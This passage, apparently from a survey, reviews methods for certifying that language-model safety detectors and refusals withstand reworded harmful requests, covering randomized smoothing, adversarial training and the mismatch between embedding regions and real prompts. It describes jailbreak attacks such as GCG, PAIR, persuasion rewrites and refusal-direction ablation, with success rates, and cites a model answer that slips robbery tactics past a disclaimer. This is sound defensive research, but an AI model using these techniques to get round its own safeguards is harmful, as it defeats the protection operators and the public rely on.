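The formula follows from the knapsack argument. A copy's relative likelihood under the two prompts depends only on its position along the line joining them. The worst detector therefore flags only the copies on the original's side of a flat boundary. If it flags a share $p_A$ of the original's copies, the boundary lies $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ away from the original. The attacker's prompt is closer to the boundary by $d$, and dividing the remaining distance by $\sigma$ gives the formula. At a threshold of 0.5, the certified radius is $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$.

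Swaps at different positions change different coordinates, so their squared lengths add. If each of $k$ swaps moves an embedding by $\delta$, the total distance is $\delta\sqrt{k}$. With $p_A = 0.99$ and $\sigma = \delta = 0.5$, the radius is 0.5 × 2.33 = 1.16. Five swaps give a total distance of 1.12, which leaves a guaranteed score of 0.54. Six swaps give 1.22, and the guarantee drops to 0.45. If no substitute in the locked-house table were more than 0.5 from the original word, this certificate would cover all 288 prompts. Masking could certify at most one swap in the same request.

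Because of the square root, each additional swap adds less to the distance the certificate must cover. If a detector flags all 100,000 noisy copies, $p_A$ is at least 0.99995 with 99% confidence. With $\sigma = \delta$, the certificate then covers 15 swaps.

Reaching such scores is the hard part. In a model whose embeddings have 4,096 coordinates, noise with $\sigma = 0.5$ moves each embedding by about 32, or 64 times the length of the swap. But the noise is spread over thousands of directions, and its typical size along the line between any two words is only 0.5. The best possible test would confuse two words that are 0.5 apart 31% of the time, but two words that are 5 apart only about once in 3.5 million. Noise can therefore blur synonyms while leaving unrelated words distinct, provided that synonyms are closer together than unrelated words. An ordinary detector has not been trained on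 such vectors, so it would need training on noisy embeddings.

Cheng and colleagues object that Gaussian noise is ill-defined for tokens, which are discrete. Adding the noise to embeddings avoids this problem mathematically, since the network accepts any vector. But the operator must be able to feed vectors into the model, and a customer who can only submit text cannot.

### Results on classifiers

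Most published work of this kind concerns small classifiers. In *Text-CRS*, Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2023) used a different kind of noise for each way of altering a text. For synonym swaps, they used a "staircase" distribution, whose probability falls in steps with distance, so close synonyms are more likely replacements than distant ones. They shuffled positions at random for reordering, set random embeddings to zero for deletion, and used Gaussian noise for insertion, since an inserted word can be anything.

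They considered the uniform choice of synonyms in SAFER unrealistic. But an attacker doesn't have to follow any distribution, so the choice of noise affects how much a verifier can certify, not whether the certificate is sound. On news and reviews, with LSTM and BERT classifiers, they report an average certified accuracy of 81.7% across several kinds of alteration, not just synonym substitution. Their survey also lists an earlier method, CISS, which uses Gaussian noise to certify substitutions for any type of classifier. Its certified radius is a distance that, according to the survey, doesn't translate into a number of changed words.

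Text-RS, a method by Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Random Smooth-based Certified Defense against Text Adversarial Attack*, gives each word its own noise level. If $\delta_i$ is the distance from word $i$ to its farthest synonym and the attacker changes $k$ words, the condition for a certificate with two labels is

$$\sigma_i \ge \frac{\sqrt{k}\;\delta_i}{\Phi^{-1}(p_A)} \quad \text{for every word } i.$$

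The paper's general formula divides $k$ by the length of the text, which would allow noise ten times too weak in a 100-word text. The correct formula leaves $k$ undivided, as the paper does in its one-word case. A developer also cannot meet the condition just by raising $\sigma_i$, because more noise usually lowers $p_A$.

The theorem also assumes that the original and altered text receive the same noise. But Text-RS bases the noise for each word on the distances between that word's synonyms, so swapping the word can change the noise, and the theorem doesn't cover this case.

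The experiments report accuracy under attack, not certified accuracy, so the results are only upper bounds on robust accuracy. A convolutional network trained with Text-RS classified 80.6% to 85.1% of film reviews correctly under five attacks, compared with 77.4% to 81.4% for one trained with interval bound propagation. BERT's accuracy with Text-RS was much lower, at 37.8% to 40.5% under three attacks designed around BERT-style models, compared with 7.3% to 13.1% after ordinary training.

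### Counting tokens and distance together

*Certifying Robustness Large Language Models via Discrete-Continuous Randomized Smoothing* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) extends the approach to models that generate text. Its method randomly selects a subset of tokens and adds Gaussian noise to embeddings, so the certificate depends on both how many tokens changed and how far their embeddings moved.

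An invented example illustrates why it helps to count both. Suppose each copy hides every token with probability 0.5. With hiding alone, one swap can lower the score by up to 0.5, whatever the new word is. Now add Gaussian noise to the visible tokens. When the changed token is visible, a swap of length $\delta$ can lower the score by at most

$$2\,\Phi\left(\frac{\delta}{2\sigma}\right) - 1.$$

For $\sigma = \delta = 0.5$, this expression is 0.38. The token is visible only half the time, so the total loss is at most 0.19. For an unrelated word at a distance of 5, the expression is almost 1, and the limit returns to 0.5.

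The method mainly targets harmful requests with text appended to them. Gaussian smoothing needs a fixed number of vectors, but appending text makes a prompt longer, so the method pads the prompt with dummy tokens and treats an appended string as a replacement for them. It then certifies against any string of the same length as the padding. Synonym swaps that replace one token with another don't need padding, but they alter the request itself, so a guarantee for appended strings doesn't cover them.

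### Noise as a defence without a proof

*Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (Hase, Rashid and colleagues, 2025) presents RESTA, a defense that adds noise to embeddings to disrupt attacks but doesn't certify robustness. The model processes ten noisy copies of the user's prompt in parallel, predicts a next token from each, and adds the most common prediction to all ten. After 20 tokens, the voting stops and the model continues its answer from the original prompt, because an answer that opens with a refusal usually remains one.

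Hase and colleagues tested RESTA on Vicuna-13B, an older open chat model. They used GCG attacks, which append optimized text to the request, and PAIR attacks, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request until the attack works. The last column gives the share of test prompts whose instructions the model followed.

| Defence | GCG attacks that succeed | PAIR attacks that succeed | Instructions followed |
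|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 84.1% | 47% |
| SmoothLLM | 7% | 65.8% | 24% |
| RESTA, strong noise | 2% | 30.4% | 27.5% |

With weaker noise, the model followed 44.4% of instructions, but half the PAIR attacks succeeded. RESTA disrupted the appended strings more easily than the rewritten requests, which are closer to a synonym attack because they spread the harmful meaning through natural wording. The attack prompts came from a public collection built against the undefended model, so an attacker who prepared prompts against the model with RESTA might do better.

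The noise in these results can't support a certificate for synonyms. Hase and colleagues compared four kinds of noise, and the table uses the one that only lengthens or shortens each embedding along its own direction. All noisy copies of "secretly" lie on one line through the origin, and copies of "covertly" usually lie on another. The two sets don't overlap, so the detector's results on one prompt don't limit what it does on the other. Ordinary Gaussian noise, which they also tried, would avoid this problem.

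### Training against the worst perturbation

Adversarial training teaches a model using inputs that currently fool it. In each round, an inner search looks for the most damaging change to a training prompt, and an outer update adjusts the model's weights so that it responds safely to the changed prompt. As the model improves, the search has to find new changes.

Searching over words makes the inner step slow because gradients give only a rough estimate of a swap's effect, so an attack such as GCG tries many candidates and runs the model on each. If embeddings can vary continuously, the gradient gives a direction for adjusting every coordinate at once. The attack takes a small step in that direction, recomputes the gradient and repeats, moving the embeddings back whenever they leave the permitted region.

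Dong and colleagues applied this to synonyms in 2021, using the convex hull of each word's synonym set as the region. The search moves word $i$ to a weighted average of its synonyms' embeddings,

$$v_i = \sum_{w \in S(x,i)} a_{iw}\, \phi(w), \qquad a_{iw} \ge 0, \quad \sum_w a_{iw} = 1,$$

and adjusts the weights $a_{iw}$. An extra term favours averages dominated by a few words, because an even mixture of "enter" and "infiltrate" may not resemble anything a user could type. Every prompt in $B(x)$ is a possible choice of weights, so the region covers all 288 locked-house prompts.

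That coverage still doesn't amount to a certificate. Gradient steps can stop at a point that isn't the worst, so the damage they find is a lower limit on the true maximum:

$$\text{damage found by the search} \;\le\; \text{worst damage in the region} \;\le\; \text{limit computed by a verifier}.$$

Certified training with boxes lowers the right-hand quantity, while adversarial training lowers the left-hand one. In the comparison by Zhang, Yao and colleagues, a convolutional network trained with the hull method correctly classified 77.2% to 80.9% of film reviews under attack, about the same as one trained with interval bound propagation. Only interval bound propagation also provides a way to certify individual reviews.

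### From classifiers to chatbots

Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, brought the idea to chat models. Their method, continuous adversarial training, uses a ball around each token's embedding instead of a synonym hull. For a harmful prompt $x$ with a harmful answer $\hat{y}$, the inner search looks for the shift

$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \varepsilon} \log P(\hat{y} \mid \phi(x) + \delta),$$

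where $\delta_i$ is the shift of token $i$. The outer update then minimizes

$$\log P(\hat{y} \mid \phi(x) + \delta^*) - \log P(y \mid \phi(x) + \delta^*) - \log P(u \mid v).$$

The first term makes the harmful answer less likely. The second makes the refusal $y$ more likely. In the experiments, $y$ was always "Sorry, I can't do that." In the last term, $u$ is a good answer to an ordinary request $v$. Without this term, the model could minimize the loss by refusing everything.

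Ten gradient steps were enough for the inner search. R2D2, an earlier method that trains on GCG attacks, needed about 128 times as much computation per attack as the new method, and at least 299 times as much for the whole training run. One weight update took 26 minutes with R2D2 and 3.2 seconds with the new method, although R2D2's batches were four times as large.

Training on shifted embeddings also made the models harder to attack with real text. After this training, PAIR succeeded on 10% of requests to Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 40% after R2D2. Training another model, Gemma, on the same data without the shifts gave no such benefit. Across several versions of Gemma, resistance to embedding shifts was almost perfectly correlated with resistance to GCG (r = 0.99). Phi-3-mini withstood every attack in the main tests, but these used only 40 requests, so zero successes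 are statistically compatible with a true attack success rate of up to 7%.

The transfer is somewhat surprising because the training balls were small. Their radius was 5% to 10% of the average embedding length, whereas the embeddings of synonyms at Ye and colleagues' similarity limit are about 63% of that length apart if both have the average length. The balls may therefore have contained few or no synonyms.

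Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, offer an explanation based on a much simpler model. It is a transformer without softmax that sees $N$ worked examples of a linear relationship and predicts the next value. An attacker may move the last $M$ inputs by up to $\rho$ each. Fu and Wang prove that the error after training is at most a constant plus a multiple of

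$$\frac{(1 + M\rho^2/N^2)\,\sum_i s_i^4}{s_{\min}^4 + \varepsilon^4},$$

where the $s_i$ are the factors by which the embedding matrix stretches its inputs in different directions. A larger training radius $\varepsilon$ lowers this limit, even though the attacker changes the inputs and not the embeddings. But the fraction stays the same if the embeddings and $\varepsilon$ double together, so a model that learns larger embeddings could cancel the benefit. The theorem makes the transfer plausible without proving it for a chatbot.

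### How well the robustness carries over to rewording

Transfer is weaker when an attacker rewrites the request instead of appending a string to it. Xhonneux and colleagues trained their models on commands such as "Tell me", and found that models that refused a harmful command would often comply when the same request began with "Could you please".

Dékány, Balauca and colleagues (2025) compared types of attack in *MixAT*. Besides GCG and PAIR, they used PAP, which rewrites a request with one of 40 persuasion strategies. They also tested latent adversarial training, which shifts the activations in a model's hidden layers instead of its input embeddings. The attack columns show the share of 40 harmful requests on which each attack succeeded, and "any attack" also counts four kinds of prompt not listed here. The last column shows how many of 250 harmless requests the model answered from XSTest,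 a test for needless refusals.

| Model and training | GCG | PAP | PAIR | Any attack | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, original | 47.5% | 45.0% | 67.5% | 90.0% | 98.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, embedding shifts | 7.5% | 30.0% | 70.0% | 82.5% | 48.4% |
| Llama 3 8B, latent shifts | 0.0% | 22.5% | 20.0% | 40.0% | 63.6% |
| Llama 3 8B, paraphrases with embedding shifts | 22.5% | 0.0% | 2.5% | 25.0% | 40.0% |
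| Qwen2.5-32B, original | 70.0% | 60.0% | 97.5% | 100.0% | 98.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, embedding shifts | 12.5% | 27.5% | 65.0% | 82.5% | 42.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, paraphrases with embedding shifts | 7.5% | 0.0% | 2.5% | 7.5% | 47.2% |

Embedding shifts stopped most GCG attacks but did little or nothing against PAIR on Llama 3 8B, where the increase was one request. The figures for latent adversarial training come from a model its developers published. When Dékány and colleagues retrained that model from the public code, at least one attack worked on 67.5% of requests.

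Fu and Wang found better transfer in their tests, where training with embedding shifts cut PAIR's success rate from 41.8% to 5.0% on Llama 3.1 8B and from 64.4% to 7.8% on Vicuna-7B. They used different requests and averaged over five attempts with each attack prompt, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable. But both show that robustness to nearby embeddings doesn't determine how a model responds to rewritten text.

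The paraphrase rows in the table show results for MixAT, which rewrites a training prompt and then searches the ball around the rewritten version. This helps most against PAP, the kind of rewriting used in training, but it also helps against PAIR, which the models had not trained on.

Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, argue that many failures come from training on embedding balls around too few prompts, rather than from searching those balls badly. If the training set has only one wording per request, most natural wordings fall outside every ball. To add more wordings, they use a diffusion language model, which can start from a harmful answer and generate prompts that would lead to it. For each request, they generated 1,000 prompts, kept the 16 that worked best and trained on embedding shifts around those.

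Attacks using other prompts from a diffusion model succeeded for 88% of requests on Llama 3 8B after ordinary training with embedding shifts, 94% after latent training, 77% after a version of MixAT and 32% after the new method. On Qwen2.5-14B, the new method reduced the figure to 14%. These attacks are of the same kind as the training, which favours the new method. But even counting the best of five attacks, the method left only 36% of requests vulnerable on Llama and 18% on Qwen.

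Both the generated prompts and the embedding shifts made attacks less successful. When Hu and colleagues trained Llama on the generated prompts without embedding shifts, diffusion attacks succeeded on only 23% of requests, but an attack that tries many random alterations of the text succeeded on 88%. With shifts, that attack never succeeded. In a separate comparison, going from one generated prompt per request to 16 reduced the success of diffusion attacks from 54% to 22%.

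Training with embedding shifts doesn't always work better than training on written attacks. *SecPO* (2026) studies prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model is processing for someone else. Training Llama 3.1 8B on fixed, written attacks reduced the attack success rate to 1.8%. Six versions that used embedding shifts instead left it between 2.2% and 7.0%.

None of these experiments on chat models limits the attacker to a synonym set, so they can't show what share of requests a model would refuse in every wording in $B(x)$. Simple synonym swaps might still succeed where elaborate rewriting failed.

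### The cost in needless refusals

A model that refuses everything satisfies any refusal certificate, so robustness figures mean little without a measure of helpfulness. In the comparison by Dékány and colleagues, training with embedding shifts roughly halved the share of XSTest's harmless requests that Llama 3 8B answered. These requests are designed to resemble harmful ones. Some models lost less helpfulness on plainly innocent questions. Zephyr still answered at least 95% of 40 simple requests after training with embedding shifts, compared with 30% after R2D2. Llama 3 8B answered only 65% of the simple requests after training with embedding shifts.

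Multiple-choice tests of knowledge don't detect this damage. Llama 3 8B lost less than three points on one such test, MMLU, which evaluators usually run without the formatting used for chat. Xhonneux and colleagues warn that a model can do well on such a test and still reject most requests in conversation.

Training with embedding shifts can also lower the quality of a model's answers. Fu and Wang had a judge model compare each model's answers with those of an older reference system. After the training, Mistral-7B's win rate fell from 91% to 16%, and Llama 3.1 8B's fell from 86% to 46%. Fu and Wang's theory suggests that an embedding matrix should stretch its inputs by similar amounts in every direction, so they added a penalty for unequal stretching. The penalty raised Vicuna-7B's win rate from 37% to 65%, though the PAIR attack's success rate also rose, from 7.8% to 16%. It lowered Llama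 3.1 8B's win rate further, to 30%.

Another approach gives more weight to training examples with higher loss. WARDEN, introduced in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026), weights an example with loss $\ell$ in proportion to $e^{\ell/\lambda}$, with a small constant added to $\lambda$ for stability. If the divisor is 1, an example with a loss of 3 counts about seven times as much as one with a loss of 1. When combined with one form of embedding training on Mistral-7B, WARDEN cut the average success rate of four kinds of attack from 44% to 21%.

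On Llama 3 8B, one version of WARDEN reduced the attack success rate to zero, but the model then answered only 65% of simple harmless questions. Another version cut the success rate from 6.25% to 4.5% with little loss of helpfulness. The objective that Zhang, Birrell and colleagues describe as worst-case covers the worst way of weighting the training examples, and it doesn't limit what the model does with other prompts.

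Training can also make a model more resistant to one version of an attack but more vulnerable to another. Abbas and Petrova (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, studied an attack that requires access to a model's internals and deletes from its activations the direction most closely linked to refusal. Latent adversarial training made Llama 2 7B more resistant when the direction came from a different model. When the attacker computed the direction from the trained model itself, that model was more vulnerable than versions trained with embedding shifts or ordinary safety examples.

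## Does a region of embedding space contain the right prompts?

Certificates based on embeddings cover regions of embedding space, but users send text. A region can leave out some wordings of a harmful request and include prompts that a model ought to answer. Casadio and colleagues call this mismatch between geometry and meaning the embedding gap. Most vectors don't correspond to any text, so a verifier can't simply translate a region back into the sentences it covers.

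### Replacing "house"

The synonym table for the locked-house request lists "dwelling" as a substitute for "house", so a box built from the table contains "dwelling". A ball around "house" contains "dwelling" only if the ball is large enough, and the balls that verifiers have certified in three-layer transformers probably contain few synonyms.

"Domicile" has the same meaning but isn't in the table. Adding it is easy if the model reads it as one token. If the tokenizer splits it into two, the request grows from eight tokens to nine, and a region with one box for each of eight positions can't contain it, however large the boxes are. If "surreptitiously" replaces "secretly" and takes two tokens, the later words also shift, so "enter" moves to the sixth position, where the region allows only "a". The networks of Jia and colleagues avoid this problem by giving each whole word one vector, but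 most language models use smaller units.

A verifier could build a separate region for each pattern of token counts. If all five replaceable words had both one-token and two-token options, there would be $2^5 = 32$ patterns. A text with 100 such words would have $2^{100}$ patterns, again too many to check one by one.

Even changing the word order can take a request outside the region. "Explain how to enter a locked house secretly" uses the same eight words as the original, but its fourth word is "enter", and the synonym set for that position contains only "secretly" and its substitutes. Certificates based on the number of changed tokens have a similar limit. Those of Chen and colleagues don't cover insertions or deletions, and the reordered request counts as five substitutions. Jia and colleagues describe robustness to a known set of rewordings as necessary but not sufficient for a model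 that truly understands language.

A region can also include harmless prompts that the model should answer. Replacing "house" with "puzzle box" makes the request harmless, and a region for eight tokens excludes that prompt only because "puzzle box" is two words. The length limit doesn't exclude "Explain how to secretly enter a locked level", which is a reasonable question about a video game, because "level" is one word.

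Suppose embeddings had two coordinates, with "house" at (0, 0), "home" at (1, 1), "residence" at (2, 2), "dwelling" at (3, 3) and "level" at (2, 1). The box around the four synonyms contains "level", and so does a ball around "house" that reaches "dwelling". The convex hull of the synonyms is the line segment from (0, 0) to (3, 3), which doesn't contain "level". A verifier can therefore certify a detector on the box or the ball only if the detector flags the harmless question about the game, which causes a needless refusal.

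A box around four words is less likely to contain a fifth when there are hundreds of coordinates, because the fifth word has to be within range in every one. A developer can also find any unwanted words by comparing each word in the vocabulary with the box, but this doesn't find the points in the box that match no word.

### Synonyms of synonyms

Giving all synonyms the same vector would close the gap, but it would also merge 19,122 of 50,000 words, including "good" and "bad", into one class and destroy the information that distinguishes them. Jia and colleagues found that 24,389 of the remaining 30,878 words had no neighbours, so each would be in a class of its own. Only about 6,500 words would be in classes of intermediate size.

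Synonymy isn't transitive, so two words can each be close in meaning to a third without being close to each other. "Secretly" is close to "quietly", "quietly" to "calmly", and "calmly" to "safely". Each step looks acceptable, but together they turn "Explain how to secretly enter a locked house" into "Explain how to safely enter a locked house", which could come from someone who has lost a key.

This also limits what a developer can require a certificate to prove. Suppose the model must refuse every harmful request and all its one-word rewordings, and the developer counts each rewording as a harmful request too. The requirement then extends from one rewording to the next until the model must refuse the person with the lost key. Fixing the synonym sets from the original text, as Jia and colleagues do, prevents this but makes the certificate depend on the starting text. A proof for the request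 with "secretly" covers "quietly" but not "calmly", while a proof that starts from "quietly" might cover both.

Whether one word can replace another also depends on context. For example, "enter" and "access" are interchangeable for a house but not for a competition. The language-model filter described earlier removes some substitutes that don't fit, but because it measures how natural a phrase sounds, it may keep "enter a locked level", which sounds natural to people who play games.

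### Points that match no word

Some vectors in a region match no text. Experiments show that a model may treat these vectors differently from the nearest real prompt, so they may matter to the verification.

Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Safety Alignment*, used such vectors as a defence. They added random noise to a prompt's embeddings, had the model answer, and scored the answers for harmfulness with OpenAI's moderation service. They used the scores to estimate which direction would make the answer less harmful, moved the embeddings that way, and repeated the process. On five chat models with 1 billion to 20 billion parameters, this removed nearly all the answers the service had flagged, usually within two steps. The original token always remained the closest one to each shifted vector.

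The same written prompt can therefore get a harmful answer from its real embeddings and a safe one from nearby vectors. The opposite case is a problem for certification, because the model refuses the real prompt but answers at a nearby point. The attacks used in continuous adversarial training search for such points and often find them in models without that training. If a region contains one, even a perfect verifier has to report that the property is false there, although the model may refuse every prompt a user could type. Tighter bounds can't fix this, because the error is in the choice of region. Saglam and Kalogerias don't compare the size of their shifts with certified radii, so their result doesn't show how often a region of practical size would have this problem.

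### Certificates that cover any word

*Assessing Robustness of Text Classification through Maximal Safe Radius Computation* (La Malfa, Wu and colleagues, 2020) gives certificates that don't depend on a synonym list. The maximal safe radius is the distance from a text's embedding to the nearest point where the classifier changes its label. Computing it exactly is NP-hard, so the paper uses linear bounds to find a smaller radius that is guaranteed to be safe. For some words in some film reviews, this smaller radius was greater than the diameter of the embedding space, so replacing such a word with any other, related or not, provably leaves the label unchanged.

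These results came from small convolutional networks whose word vectors had few coordinates. On single sentences from film reviews, the average certified radius for one changed word fell from 27.8% of the diameter with 5 coordinates to 14.1% with 10, 2.3% with 25 and 0.2% with 100. The embeddings of chat models have thousands of coordinates.

Such a certificate makes sense for a long review, where many words express the opinion and no single word should decide the label. But in an eight-word request, one word can determine whether the request is harmful. A detector that flags the locked-house request no matter what word replaces "secretly" will also flag "Explain how to legally enter a locked house".

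The same problem affects attacks. La Malfa and colleagues took the 1,000 or 10,000 nearest replacements for a word, kept those with a suitable part of speech, and searched for any that changed the label. In one review, replacing "many" with "worst" changed the label from positive to negative. Depending on the sentence, the new label may be correct because the meaning has changed, but the search still counts it as a weakness. They acknowledge that judging similarity of meaning requires context, which their method doesn't consider.

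Chen and colleagues turn this observation into a limit on certificates that allow arbitrary replacements. Let $K$ be the smallest number of tokens whose information someone must remove to make a request harmless. Some change of $K$ tokens then produces a prompt that the detector should pass, so the largest radius within which every prompt is still harmful is at most

$$K - 1.$$

A detector can have a larger certified radius only by flagging prompts that are no longer harmful. If changing "secretly" to "legally" makes the locked-house request harmless, then $K = 1$ and the limit is zero. In that case, a detector certified on the original request against even one arbitrary swap must also flag the harmless version.

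The limit of 2.12 tokens given earlier for the AdvBench requests is an average of $K - 1$, so a typical request had about three key tokens. Chen and colleagues estimated these numbers by reading the requests. When they repeated each request five times in one prompt, the average limit rose to 14.6, because someone would have to neutralize every copy. The certified radius of a Llama-3-8B detector rose only to about 6.8, which leaves more room for better proofs on long prompts.

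The limit doesn't apply to a certificate restricted to synonyms. If the table is sound, all 288 prompts in $B(x)$ are harmful, including those that differ from the original in all five replaceable words. A detector can flag every one of them and still pass the request containing "legally". Neither the number of changed words nor a distance can reliably distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Chen and colleagues suggest that future certificates may need measures based on meaning.

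### Regions drawn around whole sentences

Casadio and colleagues use a different approach that handles rewordings of any length or order. As in the safeNLP problems from the verification contest, an encoder turns each sentence into one vector, and the proof covers only the small classifier that labels the vector. Substituting "domicile" or changing the word order therefore doesn't misalign positions.

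The two tasks are also the same as in the contest. The robot dataset, R-U-A-Robot, has 6,800 sentences. Half of them, counting the ambiguous cases, call for a chatbot to disclose what it is. The other dataset has 1,417 medical questions, on which a chatbot should avoid giving advice, and 1,500 other questions. With normal training, the classifier labelled about 94% of test sentences correctly on each task.

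Casadio and colleagues compared fixed-size cubes around each sentence's vector with boxes that each enclose the vectors of a sentence and several altered versions of it. For the robot questions, the alterations included dropping or repeating a word and changing the word order or verb tense. For the medical questions, a language model called Polyjuice rewrote the sentences.

They also rotated the data so that the directions of greatest variation lined up with the sides of the boxes, which can make a box much tighter. In the earlier example, "enter", "access" and "infiltrate" lie on a diagonal line. The upright box around them is a square, but after a 45-degree rotation the smallest box is the line itself.

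Two measures describe the result. "Verifiability" is the share of regions that a verifier can certify. "Generalisability" is the share of a set $V$ of new sentence vectors that fall inside at least one of the regions $S_1, \dots, S_l$:

$$\frac{|V \cap (S_1 \cup \dots \cup S_l)|}{|V|}.$$

Casadio and colleagues filled $V$ with 144,500 altered robot questions and 11,209 altered medical questions. The table gives their results for the normally trained classifier and ERAN, a verifier that computes bounds. The single large box in the last row leaves out known sentences of the other class.

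| Regions | Robot: new sentences inside | Robot: regions certified | Medical: new sentences inside | Medical: regions certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cubes, ±0.005 | 1.95% | 88.67% | 0.09% | 97.86% |
| Cubes, ±0.05 | 38.47% | 0.00% | 28.49% | 5.00% |
| Boxes around altered sentences | 47.67% | 1.80% | 28.74% | 50.09% |
| One box for the whole class | 50.91% | 0.00% | 37.13% | 0.00% |

The small cubes are easy to certify but almost useless, because on the medical data 989 of them contained only 10 new sentences in total. A paper that reported only the 97.86% would be very misleading about what the proofs cover. Cubes ten times as wide contain many more sentences, but their volume is $10^{30}$ times as large, and most of the proofs fail.

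For the medical questions, the shaped boxes contain about as many new sentences as the larger cubes. ERAN certified ten times as many boxes as cubes, even though the boxes' average volume is about 200 times greater, so a region's shape matters as well as its size. For the robot questions, the boxes contain nearly half the new sentences while filling less than $10^{-22}$ percent of the space that the training data spans, but ERAN certified fewer than one in 50 of the boxes.

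Casadio and colleagues raised these numbers with adversarial training, using the boxes as the regions to search. They then certified the results with Marabou, a complete verifier that is practical for networks this small. The share of medical boxes certified rose from 61.57% with normal training to 82.24%, and the share of word-alteration boxes certified for the robot questions rose from 11.69% to 45.12%. Adding the rewritten medical questions to the training data, without any search, lowered the medical figure to 38.22%.

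These figures count all the regions and the sentences in them separately. A later experiment measured the more useful quantity, the share of altered sentences that fall inside certified regions. It used boxes around versions with altered characters and words, and paraphrases by Vicuna, a chat model. In the best case, certified regions contained 70.6% of the altered medical questions but only 21.65% of the altered robot questions. The classifier may label the others correctly, but this has not been proved.

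Both percentages probably overstate how well the boxes cover what users would write. The new sentences were made by altering the same sentences that the boxes surround, with many of the same techniques. The experiments don't include the harder test of a user who asks the question in an unrelated way.

### Whether the paraphrases keep their meaning

A box shaped by paraphrases is reliable only if the paraphrases keep the original sentence's label. Vicuna turned "How long will I be contagious?" into "How many years will I be contagious?", which is still a medical question. But it also rephrased a message asking whether the chatbot was human as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which no longer asks about the chatbot's identity. If the second sentence helps to shape a box, the proof requires the wrong label for that sentence.

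Casadio and colleagues asked two people to judge 290 pairs of original and altered sentences. One judged that about 88% of the alterations kept the original label, and the other said 85%. They often disagreed about which ones did, partly because it isn't always clear which questions call for disclosure.

Small error rates add up when a box surrounds many alterations. If each of 16 alterations had an independent 12% chance of changing the label, 87% of boxes would include at least one with the wrong label. Real errors probably cluster in the sentences that are hardest to rephrase, so the true share may be lower. Discarding alterations whose vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.6 or less with the original slightly increased both the share of boxes certified and the share of sentences inside them. But this filter uses the same encoder whose reliability is in doubt.

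A third measure, the "embedding error", is the share of regions that contain at least one sentence from the wrong class. It never exceeded 0.09%, or about three of the 3,400 boxes for robot questions, and was zero for the medical data. One of the wrong-class sentences was "You a liar", an altered form of "Are you a liar". Casadio and colleagues conclude that the problem exists but is not severe.

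However, the measure can miss many errors. It tests the regions only with altered versions of known sentences from the other class, so, like a failed attack, it can't rule out other sentences from that class in a region. It also doesn't count paraphrases that started in the right class but lost their meaning, such as the question about taking pleasure in conversation. The human judgements suggest that such paraphrases occur at a rate much higher than 0.09%.

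### The case for an imperfect set

Defenders of certification can reply that a claim about an imperfect set of synonyms is still precise. Anyone can read the 16 words in the locked-house table and object to one or propose another. A statement that a model is "robust to rewording" can't be checked in the same way, because nobody has said which rewordings it covers.

Developers can also cover more prompts by running proofs from other starting sentences. A second proof could start from "Explain how to enter a locked house secretly" and a third from "How do burglars get into houses?", each with its own synonym table. If all three proofs succeed, the model refuses every prompt in all three sets, and the work grows only with the number of starting sentences. Jia and colleagues train against all of a word's neighbours and apply the language-model filter only when they test, so the network learns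 to handle more substitutions than the certificate requires.

Removing unwanted prompts is harder. Casadio and colleagues shrink a box by moving one side just far enough to exclude a known harmless sentence. They choose the side whose move cuts out the fewest wanted sentences. Close variants of the harmless sentence may still be inside the box.

Casadio and colleagues consider false alarms more tolerable than missed requests in a safety filter, because a needless refusal is inconvenient while a missed dangerous request may cause harm. They propose building certified regions around a carefully chosen set of high-risk medical questions and sending any message that falls inside to a tightly controlled system. The argument is weaker when false alarms are common, as they were for some of the adversarially trained chat models. It also applies only to regions meant to catch dangerous prompts. If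 a developer certified a region as containing only safe prompts, a dangerous prompt that fell inside it would be certified as safe and let through.

None of this helps against an attacker who reads the synonym table and picks a word that isn't in it. A larger table makes that harder, but each new word widens the boxes and makes the proof more likely to fail.

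## How does a guarantee about prompts become a guarantee about the answers?

A detector gives each prompt one label, but a chatbot can answer the same prompt with many different texts. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, which is typical of current models, there are about $4 \times 10^{165}$ possible texts of 32 tokens. Any of them could follow any of the 288 locked-house prompts, so there are about $10^{168}$ pairs of prompt and answer. For a text with $10^{31}$ rewordings, there are about $4 \times 10^{196}$ pairs.

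A certificate has to cover even unusual prompts, because an attacker chooses the prompt. The answer is sampled at random, so the certificate can allow some harmful answers if their total probability is small. It usually has to, because softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so a model that samples from its full distribution has a tiny chance of producing any text, including a burglary manual. The property to prove therefore sets a minimum probability of refusal, such as 0.99.

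### What to certify

Chen and colleagues describe three possible targets for a certificate: the label from a safety detector in front of the model, the first word of the answer, and a judge's verdict on the whole answer.

Certifying the detector avoids having to check the huge number of possible answers, because the model never answers a prompt labelled harmful. But the certificate doesn't cover the model's answers to prompts that the detector passes. The detectors in these experiments had instructions to label unclear requests as safe, so a veiled request could reach a model that has no certificate of its own. Wadhwa and colleagues also point out that anyone who downloads a model's weights can run it without the detector.

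Chen and colleagues would certify the first word by requiring the probability of "sure" to stay below $1/|V|$, where $|V|$ is the vocabulary size. The average token has a probability of $1/|V|$, so the most probable token has at least that much, and a model that always takes the most probable token won't choose "sure". But a harmful answer can open with something close to a refusal. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, asked Llama 3.2 3B for the best ways to rob a bank. One answer they found begins by offering only general information and stressing that robbery is a serious crime, then describes common tactics "solely for educational purposes".

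A judge that reads the whole answer can catch this. The smoothed score becomes the probability that the model, given a randomly altered prompt, writes an answer that the judge accepts. This is the most general target because the judge can check any property of a text, but the available bounds are too weak for it. With a masking probability of $\beta$, the guaranteed score after $d$ swaps is at most $\beta^d$, so the detectors described earlier needed a threshold of one flagged copy in 22,000. For answers, that threshold would guarantee only that one answer in 22,000 is safe.

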